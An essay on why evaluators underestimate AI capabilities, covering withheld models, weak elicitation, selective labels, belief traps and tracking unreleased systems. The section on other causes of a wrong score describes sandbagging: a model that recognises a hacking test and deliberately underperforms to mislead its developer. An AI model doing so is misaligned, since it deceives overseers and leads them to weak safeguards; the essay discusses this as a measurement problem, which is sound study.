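# Selective deployment and the under-estimation of AI capabilities by evaluators

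## How withheld systems and skipped tests lower capability estimates

In July 2025, the leading publicly available AI models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, fell short of the bronze-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world championship of school mathematics. The same month, OpenAI announced that an unreleased experimental model had solved five of the six problems and earned 35 of the 42 points, enough for gold, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025).

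A system's capability is what it can do on a kind of task when someone makes a serious effort to get its best work, which may be well above what it does in everyday use. An evaluator is anyone who estimates capability, such as a developer's own test team, an outside organisation, a government institute, or a firm deciding whether to adopt a product. Evaluators can observe performance only where someone chose to run the system. Selective deployment limits those cases because developers release only some systems and users give them only some tasks. If those cases differ systematically from the rest, an estimate based on them has a selection bias. Evaluators also differ in how much effort they put into elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, repeated attempts, computing budget and extra training to bring out a model's best performance in a test.

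The Olympiad result was at first OpenAI's own claim, and The Decoder noted on 19 July that nobody had yet confirmed it independently. The blog post *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes OpenAI's statement that the model had worked under the contestants' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. Google DeepMind also announced five solved problems. Even with some doubt about the details, an observer who knew only the released models would have judged AI far less capable than the systems its developers already had.

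### Where evidence goes missing

Evaluators can miss evidence of a system's capabilities at four points between its training and their estimate. The developer may not release the system. The released system may go untested on the task in question. The test may be too weak to elicit or detect what the system can do. And users may choose not to use the system for the tasks it would do best.

Developers can withhold a system permanently or delay its release. Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad* told readers not to expect this level of reasoning in a public product soon. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company would release GPT-5 soon but would not release a model of gold-medal level for many months. A reader who quoted him on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, concluded that GPT-5 might be significantly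 behind what OpenAI had in house. A developer may also hold back a finished model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. When progress is fast, delay alone is enough to cause evaluators to underestimate capabilities. If the best score on a test rises by two points a month and developers release models six months after training them, public scores trail the true frontier by twelve points.

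Evaluators can miss important capabilities even in a system on general release, because they test only for capabilities they have thought of and consider possible. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a language model whose training data include genomes. Such a model might spot biological threats that human experts miss, and an evaluator who had also missed them would have no test that would reveal this ability. The success would then be missing from the results, and readers can easily mistake a missing result for a failure.

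A weak test can miss a capability even when evaluators give the right system the right task. On the 2025 Olympiad problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a baseline accuracy of 31.6%, even with the best of 32 candidate solutions selected. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) used carefully designed prompts to check and revise the model's solutions, and it then solved five of the six problems. With the same process, Grok-4 and GPT-5 also solved five, from baselines of 21.4% and 38.1%. (GPT-5 came out after the contest, so published solutions could have been in its training data; the other two models predate the problems.) *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025) describes another language-model system that solved five of the six. Its proofs call for more caution, because human experts later found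 mistakes in some of its solutions to open conjectures.

These results show that better elicitation could close most of the July 2025 gap between bronze and gold for at least one released model, so the gap in the opening case was not simply one between released and unreleased models. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* makes a similar argument. It cites scores from the project behind *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new contest problems as soon as the organisers publish them. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest among the models released before the Olympiad and fully solved one problem when given four attempts. Epoch AI calls this performance decent, while others reported it as a failure to win a medal. The writer had argued in March that available models such as OpenAI's o3-mini seemed to have much of the raw material for the harder American olympiad problems, and he saw the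 later success of Google's Deep Think as that potential being realised. An evaluator who attributes such a gap entirely to withholding will spend money on access that would have been better spent on elicitation.

Capability estimates can also be too low because of how people use a system after its release. An accountant who trusts an AI assistant with letters but not with spreadsheets will judge it by the letters. If it would have done better on the spreadsheets, her opinion is too low, and so are the results of any survey that collects opinions like hers. The same problem can affect an experiment when participants pick the tasks, as METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, found in its trial with software developers. Laboratory tests don't necessarily correct this. Barnett and Thiergart point out that systems may perform much better in real-world use than in controlled tests, since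 the test tasks may be too narrow and users may find approaches that no evaluator tried.

### Selective labels

Statisticians say that data have selective labels when someone's earlier decision determines whether an outcome is recorded. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg, Leskovec and colleagues, 2017) explains this with bail. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody learns whether he would have come back for his hearing if released. A researcher testing whether an algorithm predicts better than judges therefore has outcomes only for the defendants whom judges released, who are not a random sample of all defendants.

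Lending has the same structure, in that the records can reveal loans that were wrongly granted but not loans that were wrongly refused. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working as a student for a company that wanted to use machine learning in microlending. Its data came from human loan officers. When the algorithm would have refused a loan that an officer had granted, he could check its decision by looking up whether the borrower repaid. When the algorithm would have granted a loan that an officer had refused, there was no repayment to look up.

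Judgements about AI are lopsided in the same way. If a manager gives an AI system a task it cannot do, she soon sees a bad result. But if she wrongly withholds a task the system could do, she gets a good result from a human employee, and her files contain no sign of the mistake.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) express the selective labels problem in terms of probabilities in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, crediting Kleinberg and co-authors and Lakkaraju's group with formalising it. Y = 1 means that the event of interest happens, X is the known features of a case, and D = 1 means that the human decision allows the outcome to be observed. The researcher wants P(Y = 1 | X), the chance of the event given the features, but the data yield P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance of the event given the features when somebody let the case go ahead.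 Applied to AI, Y = 1 means that a system succeeds at a task, X is what the evaluator knows about the system and the task, and D = 1 means that someone ran the system on the task where the evaluator could see the result.

The two probabilities are equal if the decision to go ahead carries no further information about success. It usually does carry some, because people decide based on what they expect. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that the usual corrections for an unrepresentative sample, which give more weight to underrepresented kinds of cases, work only if every kind of case has some chance of appearing in the sample. In New Hampshire, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so the data may contain no outcomes for such defendants, and any prediction a model makes about them is extrapolation. Similarly, if a developer keeps its newest models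 in house for six months, outside evaluators have no results from that generation to reweight.

The comparison with bail can mislead about the direction of the error. Judges detain the defendants they expect to behave worst, so if their predictions are any good, the released defendants behave better than the whole group would have, and the visible record is too favourable. A developer may withhold a model because it is unusually strong, in which case the visible record understates AI capabilities. The direction of the error depends on who makes the choice and why, and a little algebra makes this relationship exact.

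### The size and direction of the error

Let u be the share of systems that an evaluator does not observe. The true average over all systems is (1 − u) × (mean of observed) + u × (mean of unobserved). Subtracting it from the observed mean leaves

bias = share unobserved × (mean of observed − mean of unobserved).

Suppose developers have released seven of ten systems, which average 40% on some test, and withheld three, which would average 80%. The true mean is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 80 = 52%. An evaluator who has only the released systems reports 40%, an error of 0.3 × (40 − 80) = −12 percentage points.

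A large error requires both a substantial share of withheld systems and a difference in average ability between withheld and released systems. If developers withheld only three systems in a hundred, with the same difference in ability, the error would be 1.2 points. If they withheld half of all systems at random, the two means would tend to be equal and the expected error would be zero, so secrecy alone does not make an estimate low. The evaluator cannot compute the error and add it back, because she does not know the mean of the unobserved systems. Statistical corrections have to substitute an assumption or a range for it.

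Now suppose that companies deploy only their most promising systems. Of the same ten systems, the evaluator sees the three that average 80%, while companies withhold the seven that average 40%. She reports 80% against a true mean of 52%, so the bias is 0.7 × (80 − 40) = +28 points. This pattern is at least as natural as the other one, since firms have good commercial reasons to release only the systems that work well.

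The formula applies to tasks as well as systems. If a user gives an assistant 80% of her work, where it succeeds 50% of the time, and withholds the 20% where it would have succeeded 90% of the time, her estimate of its success rate is too low by 8 percentage points, since 0.2 × (50 − 90) = −8. But people mostly withhold tasks they expect the system to fail. When they are right, the system does better on the tasks it receives than it would on all tasks, and they overestimate it. Similarly, an evaluator who skips tests that look hopeless will get an average that is too high if her guesses are right. The average will be too low only if the system would have scored higher, on average, on the skipped tests than on the ones she ran.

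Averages come out too low when the missing systems or uses are stronger than the observed ones. A pessimistic belief can also keep estimates low by stopping the testing, even if no one is hiding a stronger system. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, models a decision-maker who accepts or rejects cases in sequence and sees outcomes only for those she accepts. She estimates the success rate as the number of successes divided by the number of observations, so her estimate stops changing once she starts to reject. Similarly, a user whose first three trials of an AI system include two failures has an estimate of one in three. If she gives up there, she falls into a belief trap, because her estimate will stay at one in three even if the true rate is two in three. If early successes had instead made her too optimistic, she would have kept using the system,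 and later failures would have lowered her estimate.

Shared pessimism is harder to notice than one person's. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose that when experts nearly always decide against a kind of case, analysts should fill in the missing outcomes with the experts' prediction. They consider this reasonable when the agreement comes from expertise, and leave the case of a shared misconception to later work. Experts could share a misconception about AI systems, because they may have formed their view on models much weaker than the current ones.

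### The best system and the average

Many evaluators care more about the most capable system than the average one. A government institute that wants to know whether AI could help an attacker break into a power company's network has to consider the best system the attacker might get, because one system that can help is a threat even if nine others can't. Companies that plan their security around rivals' models, and forecasters asking how far the field has come, also need to know what the most capable models can do. But a firm choosing a product only needs to find the best system it can buy, so it can leave unreleased models out of its comparison.

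Selection by itself can lower the estimate of the best score but cannot raise it, because the best score among the observed systems never exceeds the best score overall. Suppose the seven weaker systems in the example score 25, 30, 35, 40, 45, 50 and 55%, and the three stronger ones score 75, 80 and 85%. The table gives the error in the average and in the best score for four patterns of release.

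| Systems the evaluator sees | Observed mean | Error in mean | Best score seen | Error in best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seven weakest | 40% | −12 points | 55% | −30 points |
| All except the strongest | 48.3% | −3.7 points | 80% | −5 points |
| A mixed half (35, 45, 50, 55 and 75%) | 52% | 0 | 75% | −10 points |
| Only the three strongest | 80% | +28 points | 85% | 0 |

In the mixed half, the average is exactly right but the best score is ten points too low, so an evaluator cannot assume that one figure is accurate because the other is. The share of systems withheld is also a poor guide to the risk of underestimating the best score, which depends on whether the best system is among them. If developers released ninety-nine systems, with an average of 40% and a top score of 55%, and withheld one that would score 85%, the estimated average would be off by less than half a point. The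 estimated best score would be 30 points too low.

Limited elicitation lowers estimates of a single model's capability in the same way. A model's capability on a task is its best performance over all the prompts, tools and procedures that someone might use, and an evaluator has tried only some of them. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the test's buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Project Naptime then gave the same model a new harness, the software that supplies a model's tools and instructions, and the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. The original 5% was accurate for the method used, but it underestimated what the model could do by a factor of twenty.

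Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish lower bounds on a system's capability but not upper bounds, because a failure may only mean that nobody has found the right method. This is sound, though a failure after months of skilled work is surely better evidence of inability than a failure after an afternoon. They also caution that a lower bound established on a test does not necessarily hold outside it. A system that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but not necessarily on real tasks, which are not drawn from it.

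### Other causes of a wrong score

A model may also score low because it underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart describe a system that recognises a test for hacking ability and deliberately does badly, which leads its developer to settle for weak security. To an evaluator, this can look the same as failing to elicit a capability. Selection bias leaves out some results but doesn't distort the rest, so an evaluator can make progress by obtaining the missing systems and running the skipped tests. With sandbagging, she could test every system on every task and still get low scores. Some researchers have proposed extra training to make a model show its real ability. Barnett and Thiergart think this might work where humans can supply examples of good performance, but they do not expect it to work for abilities beyond the human range, for which no examples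 exist.

Ordinary test noise is less harmful because it shrinks as questions are added. A system that answers 40% of questions correctly in the long run will score within about five points of that on roughly two in three 100-question tests. With 10,000 questions, the typical error falls to half a point. The twelve-point shortfall in the example of the ten systems would stay the same, because asking the seven released systems more questions provides no information about the three withheld ones. A narrow margin of error around a published score does not protect against selection bias, and may make the score seem more reliable than it is.

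Noise biases results upward when an evaluator reports only the highest of several scores. If seven systems each have a true success rate of 40% and are tested independently on 100 questions, the highest score will average about 47% by luck alone. The highest score can therefore overstate the ability of the best system tested while still understating that of the best system in existence. Retesting the top scorer corrects only the overstatement.

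Leaked questions also inflate scores. *MathArena* reports strong signs that models had encountered the problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, before being tested on them, since the problems were widely available online. More attempts and better prompts would not correct such scores. Evaluators need new questions, which the project gets by testing models on each competition as it appears.

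## Checking whether a low estimate is preventing its own correction

The user who gave up on an AI system after two failures in three trials stopped testing because those failures had lowered her estimate of it, so she got no new results that could correct the estimate. An evaluation team with more models than staff can fall into the same belief trap when it moves on from a model that did badly in its first few tests. If the failures came from bad luck or a wrongly configured tool, the team's later work will not reveal the mistake.

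Continued use corrects over-estimates but not under-estimates. Most of the errors that remain will therefore be under-estimates, even if the two kinds were equally common at first.

### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits once on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoids cold ones too. Other writers had used temperament or culture to explain why people and organisations seem averse to risk and change. Denrell and March showed that the habit of repeating whatever has worked is enough to produce the same behaviour, because it creates a bias against options that at first look worse than they are. The bias is strongest against risky and novel options. A new AI system is often both, since its results vary between attempts and nobody has a long record of it.

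Experienced people can show the effect too. The web page *Hot Stove Effect* describes research by Dittmar and Duchin on chief executives and finance chiefs. Those who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later held less debt and invested less. The page also applies the idea to trust. People who wrongly believe others are untrustworthy avoid them, so they never have the dealings that would correct that belief.

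### How often an evaluator gives up on a good system

In a simple example of this risk, an evaluator tests a system that succeeds 70% of the time, with each test independent of the others. She starts with a uniform prior, which means she considers every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. After s successes and f failures, her estimate of the success rate is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). She keeps testing only while this estimate is at least one half, which is true exactly when she has seen at least as many successes as failures.

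Let a be the probability that failures ever get ahead of successes. This happens at once if the first test fails, which has probability 0.3. If the first test succeeds, she is one success ahead, and failures must first catch up and then take the lead. Each of those steps has probability a, so

a = 0.3 + 0.7a².

The solutions are 1 and 3/7. The smaller one applies because successes outnumber failures in the long run, so she has a 3/7 chance, or about 43%, of abandoning the system for good. Seven in ten of these abandonments come after a single test, when her estimate is one third. If many evaluators followed the same rule, the estimates of those who continued would settle at 70%, the estimates of those who gave up would average 36%, and a survey of all of them would eventually show an average of about 55%.

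Over-estimates do not last under this rule. If the system succeeds only 30% of the time, every evaluator eventually drops it, after an average of two and a half tests.

A more optimistic starting estimate lowers the risk. If the evaluator begins with a prior worth two extra successes, her first estimate is 75%, and failures must outnumber successes by three before she stops. The chance of this is (3/7)³, or about 8%. However, she also spends three times as many tests on each weak system. Denrell and March warn that, in general, whatever protects a learner from rejecting good options too early also makes her persist longer with bad ones.

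She could also keep her uniform prior and reserve a fixed share of her work for exploratory tests, which she runs to learn about the system even though she expects it to fail. Suppose that after giving up she still tries the system on one task in ten. Her record then keeps growing, and a system that succeeds 70% of the time will eventually have as many successes as failures. If it starts one failure behind, catching up takes two and a half exploratory tests on average, spread over 25 tasks. She may give up again later, but she never abandons a strong system permanently. Averaged over all evaluators, including those who never give up, the rule requires fewer than two exploratory tests for each strong system.

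| Evaluator's rule | Chance of abandoning a 70% system for good | Average tests before dropping a 30% system |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 43% | 2.5 |
| Prior worth two extra successes | 8% | 7.5 |
| Uniform prior, with one task in ten kept for exploration | 0% | Never drops it completely |

These figures assume that the tests are independent. If the early failures came from a fault in the team's harness, exploratory tests with the same harness will fail too, and the team will become more confident in a wrong estimate. In that case, the team needs a different method as well as more tests.

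### Testing less without stopping

Exploratory tests prevent permanent abandonment, but they leave a smaller bias. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that estimates come out too low on average even when a poor start reduces later testing without ending it. In his example, a learner makes two observations, then ten more if their average is above the true mean but only one more if it is below.

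Suppose a system's test scores average 60 points, with a standard deviation of 20 points from one test to the next. If its first two scores average 80, ten more tests will pull the overall average down to about 63. If the first two average 40, the single extra test will raise the overall average only to about 47. High and low starts are equally likely, but low starts count for more in the final average because fewer tests follow them. Over all possible starts, the expected final average is 2.8 points too low, and about 59% of final averages fall below the true average.

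The result holds for any distribution of scores, as long as the number of later tests rises with the first average. The bias fades as tests accumulate, and it disappears if the evaluator fixes the number of tests in advance. If she tests more after a low start than after a high one, the bias reverses. A team that repeats every disappointing test but accepts every good result immediately will therefore report an average that is too high.

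Better statistics only partly solve the problem. Denrell considers learners who apply Bayes' rule correctly and give less weight to small samples. Their beliefs are right on average across many cases. But with the same pattern of two, ten and one observations, between 53% and 58% of these beliefs end up below the average they started from, depending on how noisy the observations are. The low beliefs rest on less evidence, and the learners hold them with less confidence. If a programme circulates its estimates without the number of tests behind them, its readers cannot see this difference.

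Stopping work with a model may also make the next test of it worse. In *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior* (Meyer and Zwiebel, 2007), a person or organisation gains more precise information each time it accepts an opportunity, but each rejection returns its information to a baseline. Similarly, an AI evaluation team that drops a family of models may forget which prompts suited them and let its software go out of date, so that it gets less out of them when it returns.

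### Simulated traps among early ChatGPT users

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Adopt Generative AI*, coined the phrase "belief trap" for users of ChatGPT. They obtained browsing records from a company that pays people to install tracking software. The records run from ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 to the end of May 2023. Of 11,752 active users, 1,386 tried ChatGPT at least once and 1,344 at least twice. The researchers kept only those 1,344, because they needed repeated choices to see how people learned. This excluded the 42 who tried it only once, who may include the people who fell into a belief trap fastest.

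Browsing records show users' choices but not their beliefs, so the researchers inferred the beliefs with a Bayesian learning model. In the model, each time a user wants information, she picks either ChatGPT or a search engine. She knows how useful the search engine is but is uncertain about ChatGPT. Each use of ChatGPT gives her a noisy signal of its true value to her. Her new belief is a weighted average of her old belief and the signal, with less weight on noisier signals. The more useful she thinks ChatGPT is, the more likely she is to choose it next time. The researchers then fitted the model's parameters to the users' daily choices.

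People without college education, non-white people and people with lower English literacy gained more from each use but learned about this gain more slowly. Men, younger people and those whose jobs overlapped more with what language models can do also gained more, and they learned about it faster.

Ma and colleagues simulated two users to find out what slow learning leads to. The slow learner is a non-white woman aged 35 to 47 with no college education, no searches in English and a job with no exposure to language models. The fast learner is a white, college-educated man under 35 with the highest values for English and job exposure. For each user, they simulated 10,000 ways the user's beliefs could change over time. They counted a user as trapped if, after a year, the chance of choosing ChatGPT had fallen below 1% of what it would be if the user knew its true value. Under the fitted values,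 the slow learner would choose ChatGPT about 55% of the time if she knew its true value to her, so she counts as trapped only if that falls below about 0.55%, or roughly one use every eleven days at 16 choices a day.

The slow learner was much more likely to become trapped, even when the researchers gave both users the same benefit from ChatGPT. The difference arises because her signals are noisier, with a variance about 17 times that of the fast learner's, according to the fitted coefficients. A few early experiences can therefore mislead her badly, and once she has turned to the search engine, she has few new experiences with ChatGPT to correct that impression.

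In the simulations, the slow learner's risk falls to about the fast learner's if she uses ChatGPT 200 to 400 times at the start, which amounts to less than 25 days of ordinary searching. Reading news about AI at the sample's average rate would take two to four years to have the same effect. A better product would have the same effect only if it increased her benefit by roughly 300% to 1,000% or made her learn 10 to 50 times faster.

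The researchers simulated these traps from a fitted model; they did not observe real people falling into one or train anyone to escape. "Training" here means only more use, which is bound to help because the model assumes that every use gives unbiased evidence. In practice, someone who writes poor prompts might use ChatGPT 300 times and become surer of a low opinion. The two simulated users are also extreme, because the researchers placed both in a class with much noisier experiences, which contains about a fifth of people in the model. All the data come from members of the public who took up ChatGPT early, whereas professional evaluators have test sets, colleagues and written records. The study gives good reason to think that voluntary use can produce belief traps, but it does not show how often an evaluation programme's staff fall into them.

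### Why a failure on an easy task misleads

The evaluator in the worked example treated all failures alike, but *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) shows that real people don't. The study's subjects assumed that whatever is hard for people is hard for AI, so they took a failure on a task that people find easy as a sign of general incompetence.

For people this inference is reasonable. Someone who cannot add fractions probably cannot solve equations either, so one failure on fractions is good evidence about their overall ability. AI systems may not find problems difficult in the same order. Dreyfuss and Raux gave the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 a set of 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. It answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person, and failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty.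 For that model, a mistake on a primary-school problem was no more informative than a mistake on one from the last years of school. Later models may have a different pattern, so an evaluator would have to measure it.

In the first laboratory experiment, 911 people predicted ChatGPT's answers and 222 predicted those of a randomly chosen person. For each additional percentage point of people who got a problem wrong, the predicted success rate fell by 0.32 points for ChatGPT and 0.65 for the person. ChatGPT's actual success rate hardly changed. The average prediction for ChatGPT was 80%, close to the true figure, but subjects overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

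The researchers then showed 809 of the people in the ChatGPT group one of ChatGPT's answers to a different problem and asked them to revise a prediction. A failure lowered the prediction more if the problem was easy for people. This effect was modest. The easy and hard failures were about 68 points apart in human difficulty, which corresponds to a difference of roughly five points in the revised prediction. Successes had a larger effect in the opposite direction, raising the prediction more if the problem was hard.

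A second laboratory experiment let people learn from their own choices. For each of 60 problems, 117 participants chose between a human and an AI, then saw whether their choice had succeeded. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. When the AI had a name and a human-like manner, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for every problem, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a black box. The black-box presentation also raised the share who found the best policy from 55% to 73%. In an earlier sample of 309 people, it also reduced overuse but did not raise the share who found the best policy. The researchers suspected that many people in that sample had misjudged which problems were hard for humans, so they labelled the problems more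 clearly the second time.

Participants in this experiment mostly erred by using the AI too much, because the researchers had chosen success rates that made that mistake likely. The accompanying theory also covers too little use. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that for someone who fully equates human difficulty with AI difficulty, never using the AI is always a stable outcome, even if the AI would beat people at every task. Someone who never uses it sees no results, so any belief about it, however pessimistic, is consistent with her experience.

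Their third experiment took place outside the laboratory and used Dewey, a chatbot that answers parenting questions from a library of answers checked by people. Dewey sometimes misunderstands a question and gives a good answer to a different one. The researchers showed 905 parents and expecting parents five real exchanges. The first three answers were useful and the last two were useless. For 451 people, the useless answers were mistakes that a person might make, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the parent had asked which brand to buy. For the other 454, they were stranger, such as a reply about brands of baby food. Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless.

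The strange errors reduced belief in the chatbot's accuracy by 80% more than the human-like ones did, and trust by 75% more. When people could choose a link to either the chatbot or a collection of articles, 39% of those who had seen strange errors chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (about six people) and 3.3% of the second (about fifteen) asked it a question. These numbers are small, so the size of the effect on real use is uncertain. The link choice is firmer evidence of the first half of the loop in a realistic setting. People saw a failure, lowered their opinion and turned away from a system whose answers users mostly rated as very useful. The experiment did not test the second half, in which the low opinion persists because people stayed away.

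### Do evaluation bodies have the same problem?

Neither Ma and colleagues nor Dreyfuss and Raux studied organisations that evaluate AI professionally, and Denrell's theorems describe learners in general. Direct evidence would have to come from an evaluation body's own records of which tests it considered, which it declined, and how the systems it set aside later performed. None of these studies has such records, so it is an inference that evaluation bodies fall into belief traps, though the research on chief executives makes it hard to believe that professionals are immune.

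Much of what evaluators do should keep low estimates open to correction. A team that runs the same 500 questions on every new model will ask the next model all 500, even if the last one scored poorly. The risk comes from expensive, optional testing. If the team commissions a month of expert testing only for models that did well on the 500 questions, it gathers little further evidence about the others. If the questions are a poor guide to harder work, the team will underestimate some of those models and won't run the tests that could reveal the error.

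Other people's choices also help. According to *Hot Stove Effect*, the social environment counteracts the bias by exposing people to things they would otherwise avoid, because friends do them or a boss demands them. Competition between evaluators could do the same for AI. If five evaluators independently follow the 43% rule with the same strong system, the chance that all five abandon it is (3/7)⁵, or about 1.4%. But this works only if they publish their results and their failures are independent, so five teams that use the same faulty harness are no better protected than one.

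Public demonstrations can reach even an evaluator who has stopped testing, as the Olympiad results of July 2025 did. A success on a task that people find very hard should be especially persuasive, since such successes strongly shifted the beliefs of Dreyfuss and Raux's subjects. But people may overestimate the system if they take a gold medal in mathematics as proof of skill in unrelated work. A demonstration also depends on someone else still thinking the system or the task is worth trying, and for dull or secret work there may be nobody to give one.

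New releases are probably the most regular opportunity to correct a low estimate, since each gives evaluators a reason to test again. If an evaluator starts afresh with each of three successive models that all succeed 70% of the time, she has about an 8% chance of giving up on all three. The risk is higher if she carries over her low opinion of the first. Ma and colleagues report pessimistic figures for better products, but they acknowledge that standard learning models like theirs do not allow for upgrades during the learning period, so their figures do not settle how well new releases work as a correction. An announcement that makes people doubt their old opinion could do more to correct low estimates than the same improvement made quietly.

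### Signs in a programme's own records

To check whether a low estimate is preventing its own correction, a programme needs four facts about each combination of system and kind of task: the current estimate, the number of tests behind it, the date of the last test and the reason testing stopped. A programme that has never recorded its reasons for stopping should start by recording them, since nobody can reliably reconstruct them a year later.

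The clearest sign is that low estimates rest on fewer tests than high ones. In Denrell's example, the low starters ended with three observations each and the high starters with twelve. Low estimates may also be older, and some may refer to versions that the developer has since replaced. If the programme's summary still lists a task as beyond a family of models, and the last test was two releases ago, that entry reflects the programme's past testing more than what the current models can do.

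"It failed at something much simpler" is a weak reason for stopping unless the programme has evidence that, for AI systems, performance on the simpler task predicts performance on the harder one. A reviewer can also check whether failure at one kind of task was followed by less testing on other kinds, and whether odd, unhuman mistakes led to larger cuts in testing than ordinary ones.

If most upward revisions to the programme's estimates followed a rival's result or a public demonstration, and few came from the programme's own tests, then its testing is not correcting its low estimates.

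Retests provide a sharper check, which compares how much low scores rise with how much high scores fall. Luck alone tends to produce both changes, so a rise among the low scorers proves nothing by itself. In the example with scores around 60, retesting every system would raise the systems that started low by about 7.5 points on average and lower those that started high by only 1.9. A rise that much larger than the fall suggests that the programme has been giving up too early.

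None of these signs shows that a particular estimate is wrong, because a programme that correctly drops weak systems will also have few and old tests of them. Suppose that half the systems a programme examines are strong and succeed 70% of the time, while the other half are weak and succeed 30% of the time. If it drops each system as soon as failures outnumber successes, three in ten of the systems it drops will be strong. The length of a dropped system's record doesn't help to identify the strong ones. The proportion is the same after one test as after twenty-one, because the programme always stops when there is exactly one more failure than successes.

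The programme can find out only by retesting some of the systems it dropped. If it picks five at random, the chance that at least one is strong is about 83%. It should set the number of tests in advance, say twenty for each system, and run them all even if the first few fail.

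## Finding out which systems exist but have not been released

Retesting helps only with systems that an evaluation programme has already had access to. The programme has no record of a model that has never left its developer. On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of Anthropic that gave codenames for three such models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training the first in July, the second in August or September, and the third in September or October. Readers of the assessment therefore learned of the oldest model at least three months after its training finished.

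### Drawing up the list

An evaluator can keep a list of unreleased systems, with one row for each system she has reason to think exists. Each row should give the developer, every name the system has gone by, the evidence that it exists, the stated reason for not releasing it, any outside measurement, the date of the last check, and the date the system reached each stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, separates research, internal deployment (use inside the company that built the model) and external deployment. She should divide external deployment into access for selected partners and general release, since most evaluators are not among the partners.

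Developers' own technical publications are the best place to start. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal measurements of log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) charts these measurements, but marks one internal OpenAI model separately and leaves it out of the trend line. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) points out that this model is a further step beyond GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest release at the time. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own curve and remarked that developers rarely share such data (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the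 frontier*).

These curves are better for finding systems than for estimating their capabilities. Kaplan explains that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Mowshowitz adds that scores vary with the text used and how each developer splits it into pieces, so an evaluator cannot use them to rank OpenAI's models against Anthropic's.

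Small details of wording and numbering also provide clues. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* notes that the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI's document on the model's tests and risks) calls it the "first externally released model" to reach the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. An unreleased model may have reached the threshold earlier, but a careful writer could have chosen the same words even if none had. Evaluators should investigate such clues but not try to quantify them.

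The other entries come from outside evaluators' reports, incident reports and journalism. She should grade each entry by whether an outsider has measured the system, the developer has confirmed it exists, people with direct knowledge have described it, or someone has inferred its existence from a clue. Only entries with a measurement or a confirmed date should affect her numerical estimates.

Counting every codename as a separate system may overstate the number of unreleased systems. METR's codenames for Anthropic's models differ from the ones Anthropic uses internally, so one model may appear under two names. In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum user dprkay (2026) noticed that two entries in METR's chart, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3, share dates with public models. He took them to be different checkpoints of those models, saved at different points in training.

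An evaluator can estimate how many unreleased systems are missing from her list with a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose company documents reveal eight unreleased systems and outside reports reveal six, with four in both sets. Her list then has ten systems. The outside reports include half of the eight in the company documents, so if they also include half of all unreleased systems, there are twelve in total, which suggests that two are missing. The true number missing is probably higher, because impressive systems are more likely than dull ones to appear in both kinds of source, and closely guarded systems may appear in neither.

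### Why developers hold systems back

Knowing why a developer has not released a system helps an evaluator judge how far the system exceeds what public evidence shows and how long the gap will last.

| Reason | Typical signs | Likely effect on outside estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Staged testing | Selected testers have access and a release is near | Too low by a few weeks or months of progress |
| Safety | The developer names a dangerous ability or unreliable behaviour | Possibly far too low, if the danger comes from unusual ability |
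| Secrecy | Codenames, redactions, no published scores | Hard to judge, because outsiders lack even the dates |
| Cost | High prices, few users, a shortage of computing power | Too low for the best possible performance, but about right for what most customers can afford |
| Replacement | A newer version comes out instead | Too low until the newer version appears |

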